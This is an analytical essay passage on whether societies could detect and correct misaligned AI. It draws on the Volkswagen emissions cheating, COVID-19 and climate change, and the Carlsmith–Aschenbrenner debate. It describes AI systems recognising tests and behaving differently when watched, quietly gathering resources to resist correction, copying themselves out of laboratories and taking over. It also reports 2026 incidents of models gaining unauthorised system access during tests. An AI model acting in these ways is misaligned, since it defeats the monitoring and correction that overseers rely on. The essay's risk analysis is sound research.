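The earlier model of an epidemic assumed that people see all of the harm and become more careful as it rises. Suppose they see only a share *v* of it:

R = 3 / (1 + kvD)

D is the real number of deaths per day, and k is how strongly people respond to the deaths they know about. The epidemic stops growing when R is 1, which requires kvD = 2, so deaths settle at D = 2/(kv). The table uses k = 0.002, as before.

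| Share of deaths people see (v) | Real deaths per day | Deaths per day that people see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | no limit | 0 |

At v = 0.1, real harm is ten times higher than when people see everything. At v = 0, R stays at 3 and the epidemic slows only as it runs out of people to infect.

The last column is perhaps more worrying. Unless v is zero, people see 1,000 deaths a day no matter how many there really are, because that is the number at which their caution balances the spread. They can't tell from the deaths they see how many they are missing. If v halved every year, real deaths would double every year while the number people see hardly changed.

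Official figures can miss most of the harm even when the threat isn't hiding. India reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021, while the WHO estimated 4.7 million excess deaths, a figure India's government rejects. Those two numbers would put v at about 0.1. But v in the model is the share of the harm that people can observe by any means, and Indians could also see full hospitals and queues at crematoria, so v in India was surely higher than 0.1.

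Harm from AI might leave fewer traces of this kind. A system that was quietly acquiring money or influence might hurt nobody until it had enough to resist correction, so people would have no harm to react to while the danger grew. Better instruments raise v and keep it higher when the threat is passive, but a threat that can plan might learn about the instruments and bring v back down.

Measures that do not wait for visible harm are much less vulnerable to this problem. Halving transmission through testing and isolation still cuts deaths to a quarter, or 2,500 a day when v is 0.1. The larger cut still ends the epidemic at any value of v, even zero, if it also works on infections nobody sees. The AI equivalent would be a safeguard that applied to every powerful system, including those that had given no cause for concern.

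Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by comparing safety standards. He argues that a building storing an engineered virus capable of killing nearly everyone should withstand a nuclear attack, although nobody would ask that of a bridge. People made bridges and planes safe partly by learning from collapses and crashes. Where one failure could be final, they have to set the standard before they have any failures to learn from. He finds the record of high-security laboratories and nuclear weapons facilities "very far from comforting".

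### Volkswagen's cars

Between 2008 and 2015 the carmaker Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect official emissions tests. Regulators ran these tests in laboratories, where a car stood on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds, unlike in ordinary driving. When the software detected this pattern, the car ran its emission controls fully and met the legal limit. On the road it ran them at reduced strength. This limited wear and improved performance, but some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

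Researchers exposed this by accident. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The engineers put portable instruments in the cars and drove one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. Yet the Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

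After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and that December it announced a recall to update the software. California's engineers tested updated cars and found that they still emitted far too much. The company confessed in September 2015, when regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that it had told regulators the 2014 update was an improvement, when the update was partly meant to make the cars better at distinguishing a test from normal driving.

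The deception lasted about seven years from the first sales, including 16 months after the first evidence was published. It has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation, and several managers went to prison. Researchers estimated that the extra pollution from affected cars sold in Germany alone would cause about 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

American regulators should have been less surprised. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion after the government accused them of using software that weakened emission controls on the highway. The settlement led to road testing of trucks, and because of it the West Virginia engineers developed some of the portable equipment they later used to catch Volkswagen. But the official tests for cars stayed in the laboratory, and regulators took more than a decade to use the portable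 equipment on cars.

The case illustrates for AI why a perfect test record can mean little and why it helps to compare a system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. The comparison worked for the cars because their software followed fixed rules and could not detect the instruments in the back. A more intelligent system might suspect it was being monitored. But a system that can never be sure whether it is being watched must either behave well all the time or risk being caught, so random checks of real use could deter misbehaviour as well as detect it.

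UK AISI found in 2026 that the most advanced models can increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of tests, which it did not always put into words. However, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that four models from 2025 did little better than chance when asked to tell ordinary test tasks from real use, though two could pick out tests for sabotage.

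Once regulators knew about the cheating, they could correct it fairly easily. Volkswagen obeyed the courts and bought back or repaired the cars, which could not resist. Seven years of cheating had also not made the company more powerful than its regulators. A misaligned AI system that gained resources undetected for seven years might no longer need anyone's permission to operate.

### What people still control

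The most advanced AI systems depend on chips and electricity that people own and can withhold, whereas nobody could have stopped the COVID-19 virus by cutting off its supplies. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as roughly 800,000 American homes.

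Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, made a strong version of this argument when he reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. He thought computing power was uniquely well suited to physical control because, if a misaligned system started causing havoc, the US Navy could stop chip shipments and missiles could destroy the system's data centres. He argued that a system would need a large part of the world's computing power to take over, and that people would have no reason to let it have that much.

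Carlsmith replied that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system could be dangerous with a small share of the world's chips. The people who control the chips might also doubt that there was an emergency, or judge the political or military consequences of acting too serious. His reply weakens the case for a late rescue more than the case for controlling chips in general, because the need for chips gives governments the most influence before and during training, when a developer needs many of them in one place.

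The small number of leading developers also helps. In the earlier example of developers who might misjudge a dangerous system, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 88% with 20 developers to 41% with five. That is still high, and more people can make the mistake if a developer publishes its system for anyone to run. But a regulator could inspect five companies much more closely than it could inspect every factory, farm and car that emits greenhouse gases.

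Inspectors of AI can also see things that Volkswagen's regulators could not. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and researchers can examine some of the computation inside them. UK AISI concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well for current systems, but it expects the conditions they depend on to erode and lists more than twenty ways this could happen. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are already weakening. Developers can take steps to preserve these properties, but they have to choose to do so.

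### The option not to deploy

A developer that doubts a system's safety can keep it in the laboratory, run more tests or abandon it. Shah pointed out that health ministries had no such option with COVID-19. Carlsmith would much rather see failures in the laboratory than after release, because developers have more control there and can try to provoke the behaviour they fear.

Companies sometimes hold systems back. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes how Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair weaknesses in their software before such models became widely available. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains how the company later widened access gradually, partly by giving users specific results, such as a software repair, instead of direct use of the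 model. These restrictions were meant to stop people from misusing the models. A developer worried about the model's own objectives would face a harder decision, because a misaligned model might also behave perfectly for trustworthy customers.

The decision also usually belongs to the company that would profit from release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had bypassed the institute for the first time. The institute could not have required the company to submit the model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that it has no power to demand information, require changes to a model or block a release it considers unsafe.

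An AI system can also cause harm while it is still being tested. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because a contractor had set up the test environment wrongly. Five days later UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In all of these tests, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

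The response was quick by the standards of the earlier cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared within about a month and describes changes to how the company contains and monitors its models. The company blamed poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and it was planning an independent review. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says that its surroundings are simulated. Otherwise, developers could dismiss a genuine warning because the model seemed to think the situation was simulated.

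These incidents support Garfinkel's hope in one respect, since developers noticed misbehaviour and changed what they did. They are weaker evidence about a threat that plans, because these models failed to hide their misbehaviour, and any successfully hidden cases would be missing from the record.

### Rivals that keep each other in check

Aschenbrenner's broader reason for optimism was that human society is, in his view, "a collection of depraved agents" who keep one another in check through competition. He described China as a badly misaligned agent that probably seeks power, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but other countries restrain it. Amazon's aims also differ from humanity's, but laws and markets mostly direct it towards useful ends. He expected misaligned AI to be kept in check too, because any one system would appear in a world full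 of other powerful agents, including other AI systems.

This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a single clever machine in a world that otherwise looks like today's. Strategic opponents are not new, and societies have courts, auditors, police forces and armies to deal with them. But Carlsmith answered that rival AI systems could restrain each other while humans lost power to all of them. No single human rules the world, and people compete constantly, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans. He imagined several very powerful AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, that might hold each other in check indefinitely in a world of no use to people.

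The European empires of the late nineteenth century were fierce rivals, and each limited what the others could take. Yet together they went from controlling about a tenth of Africa in 1870 to about nine tenths by 1914. Competition among strong parties protects weaker ones only if the weaker ones remain useful as allies or can fight for themselves. China and Amazon face opponents about as intelligent as they are, but advanced AI systems may not.

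The argument therefore depends on whether people would have AI systems on their side. Aschenbrenner expected that they would, with specialised systems defending computers against attack. He thought it fairly easy to tell one system to fight another, and that American and Chinese military systems, for example, would have strong reasons not to cooperate. For people to lose control, many different systems would have to fail in the same way and deceive everyone together from the start. He found that implausible, and thought a conspiracy that large would give people many chances to catch a system deceiving them or persuade one to expose the others.

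Carlsmith thought such help valuable but doubted it would last. If nobody knows how to align advanced systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones, even without any conspiracy. These systems might each deceive people separately, for their own purposes. Anyone who wants a misaligned system to win a fight also has a reason to give it more resources and freedom, which is itself dangerous. He agreed that people should try to reward systems for truthfully exposing one another, but called this a temporary fix at best.

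Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith agreed more about what people might do with the extra time. Aschenbrenner imagined a frightening failure that people manage to stop, followed by a moratorium during which weaker, safer systems help researchers solve alignment. Carlsmith also considered help from early systems one of the main ways things could go well, but he thought a worldwide moratorium on such a profitable industry was a lot to ask. The failure that prompted it would have to come from a system capable enough to frighten every major government but too weak to succeed, and he suspected that few systems would be both.

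## What the cases share, where they differ and how much they prove

No historical case directly tests whether people could stop a misaligned AI system, so each writer has picked cases for a single feature. Soares chose virus research because it should have been easy to restrict, and Carlsmith chose climate change because so many parties gain from causing it. Comparing the cases on the same eight features makes it easier to see what each choice leaves out.

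### The cases side by side

In the table, delay means putting off restrictions or precautions. An asterisk marks an entry about AI that researchers dispute.

| Feature | COVID-19 in 2020 | Dangerous virus research | Climate change | Ozone layer | Spread of nuclear weapons | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of harm | High, but about three weeks late | Low, because the origin of COVID-19 is uncertain | Slow and spread out | Low without instruments | High since 1945 | Anywhere from obvious to hidden* |
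| Time available | Weeks | Unknown | Decades | Decades | Decades | Months to decades* |
| Cost of acting | Small before the outbreak, enormous during it | Small | Large, now falling | Small compared with the benefit | Small for countries with a strong ally | Large* |
| Number of actors | Every government and most people | Many laboratories, few funders | Nearly every firm and country | A couple of dozen large producers | About thirty interested governments | A few leading developers, perhaps many later* |
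| Substitutes | None until vaccines | Safer research | Poor at first, now cheap for electricity | Promising by 1987 | An ally's protection | Safe AI, if people can build and recognise it* |
| Who gains from delay | Hardly anyone for long | A few researchers | Energy companies and their customers | Producers, until they had substitutes to sell | Governments that want a bomb | Developers, investors and governments in a race |
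| Does the threat resist? | It adapts without planning | No | No, though companies do | No, though some factories cheated | Governments hide their programmes | Possibly, by planning* |
| Can errors be undone? | Infections can fall within weeks | Not once a virus has spread widely | Over centuries | Mostly, by about 2066 | Rarely | Yes at first, not after a takeover* |
| Result so far | Late, then strong | Little before the American funding ban | Partial | Success | Nine nuclear powers | Open |

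Of the entries about AI, only the one on who gains from delay is fairly uncontroversial. In late October, Rouhandeh (2026) put pro-AI groups' direct spending on American candidates at more than $29 million in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. Researchers disagree about the rest, even about what would be lost by acting. Grace thinks developers would lose nothing by giving up a misaligned superintelligence. Researchers also disagree about whether errors can be undone. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists, while Aschenbrenner thought governments could still destroy its data centres.

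### Which features go with success

Ozone and nuclear weapons are the clearest successes. In both cases a few parties had most of the power to solve the problem, and those who gave something up could get most of its benefits another way. Climate policy also began to work better once solar panels became a cheap alternative to coal.

Other features matter less than one might expect. Governments have had decades to deal with climate change but have used much of that time poorly. Restricting virus research would have cost little, yet governments did almost nothing to restrict it for five years after the pandemic began. Harm from COVID-19 was far easier to see than the thinning of the ozone layer, but most governments still reacted too late to prevent a large first wave.

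AI has few leading producers, as in the ozone case, but they gain a lot by carrying on, as in the climate case. Governments that hid nuclear programmes are the only threat in the table that planned how to resist being stopped. They faced opponents who had spies, satellites and larger armies, and who were at least as intelligent as they were.

Five cases can't establish which features cause success. Suppose we count ozone and nuclear weapons as successes and the other three as failures. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a certain feature, the feature would match the results perfectly, or be their exact opposite, one time in 16. With eight features assigned independently this way, the chance that at least one does so is about 40% (1 − (15/16)⁸). The risk of a false pattern is greater when people choose the features after learning how the cases turned out.

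The two features most closely associated with success also occur together in these cases, so the cases can't separate their effects. Smallpox suggests that success doesn't require having few actors, since dozens of countries had to take part before the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. But each country protected its own people by vaccinating them, while a company that gives up a profitable AI system gets no similar direct benefit.

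### What makes a warning effective

The table above describes the problem that people face. In 2026, a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI published a framework that describes the warning instead. It lists eight criteria that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. One is that the event is likely enough to happen. The table below applies the other seven to three past events. These ratings are rough, because the researchers applied the criteria only to possible AI events.

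| Criterion | What it requires | Ozone hole, 1985 | COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | People can still prevent the worst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | Its effects come within a short time | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people thought plausible | Yes | Partly | Yes |
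| Attribution | People blame the technology in question | Only after two years | Disputed | Yes |
| Backlash | It turns people against the technology | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Response available | Well-placed supporters have a policy ready | Yes | Partly | Yes, in Germany |

The criteria explain the weak response to virus research fairly well, since that warning failed on attribution. They are less useful for explaining whether a response was a good one. Fukushima meets all seven, but Germany's response probably caused more deaths than it prevented, so meeting the criteria does not ensure that people act against the right danger.

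The researchers' standard is also too strict if they mean that a warning must meet every criterion. Countries have partly corrected climate change, even though it was not sudden and has not been unexpected for the past few decades. The United States banned most CFC aerosols before anyone had measured ozone loss. A long list of requirements also makes success look unlikely almost automatically. If a warning had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of eight criteria, it would meet all eight only 17% of the time.

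Their analysis of particular AI disasters is more useful. An engineered pandemic would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never learn whether AI had helped to create it. A company's records might contain the evidence, unless the culprit split the work between several accounts or used a model that nobody monitored. People would also want AI to help find a treatment, which would weaken any backlash.

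The researchers compare two earlier attacks on infrastructure. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, a sophisticated attack that few people outside computer security remember. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and the shortages led to panic buying and White House involvement. People seem to respond much more to disruption in their own lives than to technical signs of danger. If such attacks gradually become more common, people may get used to them.

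The researchers conclude that it is quite plausible no warning will produce an adequate response. But the events they examine in detail involve people misusing AI, or armies using it as intended. They leave the case of an AI system caught trying to copy itself out of a laboratory for later work, although it bears most directly on whether society would correct AI failures. Such an attempt would be easy to attribute, but it might not frighten anyone. A forum post, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that an early attempt would look amateurish or even adorable, like a threat from a small child.

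The framework also gives little weight to the features that best distinguish the historical successes. It has no criterion for how many parties must act. It omits whether a response is available because that depends little on the particular event, even though prepared policies mattered a great deal in Montreal and Germany.

### How far one case should move an estimate

A case is stronger evidence the more its likely outcome differs between a world that can correct AI failures and one that can't. Carlsmith's 40% chance that correction fails can serve as a starting estimate. As an illustration, a botched response to some other threat might be 80% likely if institutions would fail with AI, and 60% likely if they would not. These two figures reflect the view that incompetent institutions botch most things and fairly competent ones botch a lot too.

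In a hypothetical group of 100 societies, 40 would fail with AI, and 32 of those botch the other threat. Of the 60 that would cope with AI, 36 botch the other threat. In total, 68 societies botch it, and 32 of them would fail with AI, so one botched response raises the estimated chance of failing with AI from 40% to 47%.

The same calculation is shorter with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here it is 80/60, or 1.33. A probability of 40% equals odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.33 gives odds of 0.89, which is a probability of 47%, as before. Further cases work the same way, as long as they are independent.

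| Evidence | Probability if correction would fail | Probability if correction would succeed | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 40% |
| A botched response | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 47% |
| A second botched response | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 54% |
| A success on a different kind of problem | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 42% |

Two failures and one success leave the estimate almost where it began, so the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Someone who listed five failures of this strength would correctly calculate 74%, while five successes would give 5%.

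Soares and his commenters disagree largely about the 60% chance that institutions able to handle AI would still fail a test like this. Soares thinks a ban on dangerous virus research was such an easy test that they would almost certainly have passed it. If they would have failed only 20% of the time, and incompetent institutions 90% of the time, this case raises the probability that institutions are incompetent from 40% to 75%. Mau thinks performance on one problem reveals much less about performance on another, which would bring the ratio of the two failure rates closer to 1.

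Even so, history alone could hardly justify Soares's 95%. Raising an estimate from 40% to 95% would require evidence about 28 times as likely if correction fails as if it succeeds. That would take twelve independent botched responses, each as strong a piece of evidence as those in the table. He presumably bases his number more on how powerful he expects misaligned systems to be.

Few of these cases are independent, so counting them separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The slow start in early 2020 and the weak response on virus research afterwards involved the same pandemic and many of the same agencies. American politics affected the response to both COVID-19 and climate change. Suppose that, because the same officials are in charge, a second botched response is 90% likely after the first if institutions would fail with AI, and 85% likely if they would not. The second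 case then raises the estimated probability that institutions would fail with AI from 47% to only about 48%, rather than to the 54% it would reach if the cases were independent.

Carlsmith may also have counted some of these cases in his 40%, since he wrote his report during the pandemic and discussed climate change in it. If he had counted one botched response as evidence of the strength above, his estimate without it would have been 33%, and adjusting the 40% for COVID-19 now would count it twice. Later events, such as the American ban on funding virus research, are safer to add.

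The 40% estimate also applies only if institutions have already responded badly to early AI failures. In that case, learning that they also responded badly in 2020 would be less surprising and should change the estimate less.

### The cases nobody remembers

People tend to draw their examples from failures, because governments hold inquiries and historians write books after a disaster, but few people investigate a disaster that did not happen. Suppose a society has dealt with 20 threats, half of them well, and writers remember 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. They will remember eight failures and two successes, and conclude that the society fails four times out of five.

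Grace's list of restrained technologies has the opposite bias. One remedy is to choose cases by a rule before looking at how they ended, for example by taking every threat that a national academy of sciences warned about in a given decade. Nobody in this debate seems to have tried this.

The record also makes people look too competent because it cannot include a disaster that killed everyone. Survivors will always find that their species has avoided extinction, whether through care or luck. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how this affects arguments about the Cold War. Some people find its nuclear near misses alarming, while others take them as proof that the danger was exaggerated, since no nuclear war followed. The number of near misses is better evidence of how careful people were than survival is, because a more careful world would have had fewer of them.

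### The millennium bug

Kokotajlo wondered whether the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, might be an example of a problem that governments handled well. Programmers had written years with two digits to save storage space, so computers might have read 2000 as 1900. Americans spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs and preparation. Hundreds of faults still occurred, including late Medicare payments and double charges on credit cards, but there was no serious disruption.

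The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the risk had been real and the expense necessary. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) said the repairs had prevented significant disruption in many parts of the world. John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's council on the problem, testified in early 2000 that he knew of nobody working on it who thought the danger had been imaginary. But most people now remember Y2K as something of a joke, according to an article in Newsday.

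The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points out that places that did little to prepare had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and many small businesses waited for something to break. He adds that many organisations started their 2000 financial year during 1999 without critical failures, so people could have seen before the deadline that a cheaper approach would do.

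Defenders of the repairs answer the comparison with Italy by pointing out that software companies distributed their corrections worldwide, so the countries that prepared protected those that did not (*If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, The Conversation). Quiggin replies that this does not fit the original warnings, which implied that people had to check vast numbers of devices one at a time. He seems to be right about devices. The Senate committee reports that forecasts of the failure rate for embedded chips fell from 2–3% to 0.001% after testing in late 1999. The comparison with Italy proves less about old payroll and accounting software, in which programmers found and repaired many real faults.

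Nobody is likely to settle now whether Y2K was a success or an expensive false alarm. Companies had no reason to publicise faults they had quietly fixed, and 32 countries told the international centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services reported faults in many of them. Quiggin says in a later blog post, *Y2K*, that researchers published almost no serious evaluation. Someone who counts Y2K as a success as strong as the one in the earlier example would lower the 42% to about 30%, while someone who counts it as a false alarm might leave the figure unchanged.

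On either view, institutions spent heavily on a danger before it had hurt anyone, which they did not do for pandemics. They had a fixed deadline, and each company protected itself by repairing its own computers. Quiggin also thinks managers had a personal reason to spend, because one who advised waiting would take the blame for any failure, while one who advised repairs could claim credit if nothing happened. AI developers have no agreed deadline, and a manager who advises waiting to release a system may take the blame for losing customers to a rival.

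### Political responses to AI in late 2026

By late 2026, Americans were reacting mainly to the parts of AI they could see. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in the November midterms. Voters worried about electricity bills, water and jobs, though only 1% in one Republican firm's poll said AI drove their vote. In *The AI Election* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight counted 136 races for federal office or state governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, most often over the cost of living or corruption. As with COVID-19, people responded to harm they could feel, and as with nuclear power, they may have chosen a target that does little about the largest risk, since a company can build its data centre in another town. Because only a few countries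 lead in AI, talks have been easier to arrange, but commitments have not been easier to secure. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, at a summit that *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) described as producing no major breakthroughs. In November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The ozone and climate conventions also began without binding cuts, and only the ozone convention soon led to cuts that worked.
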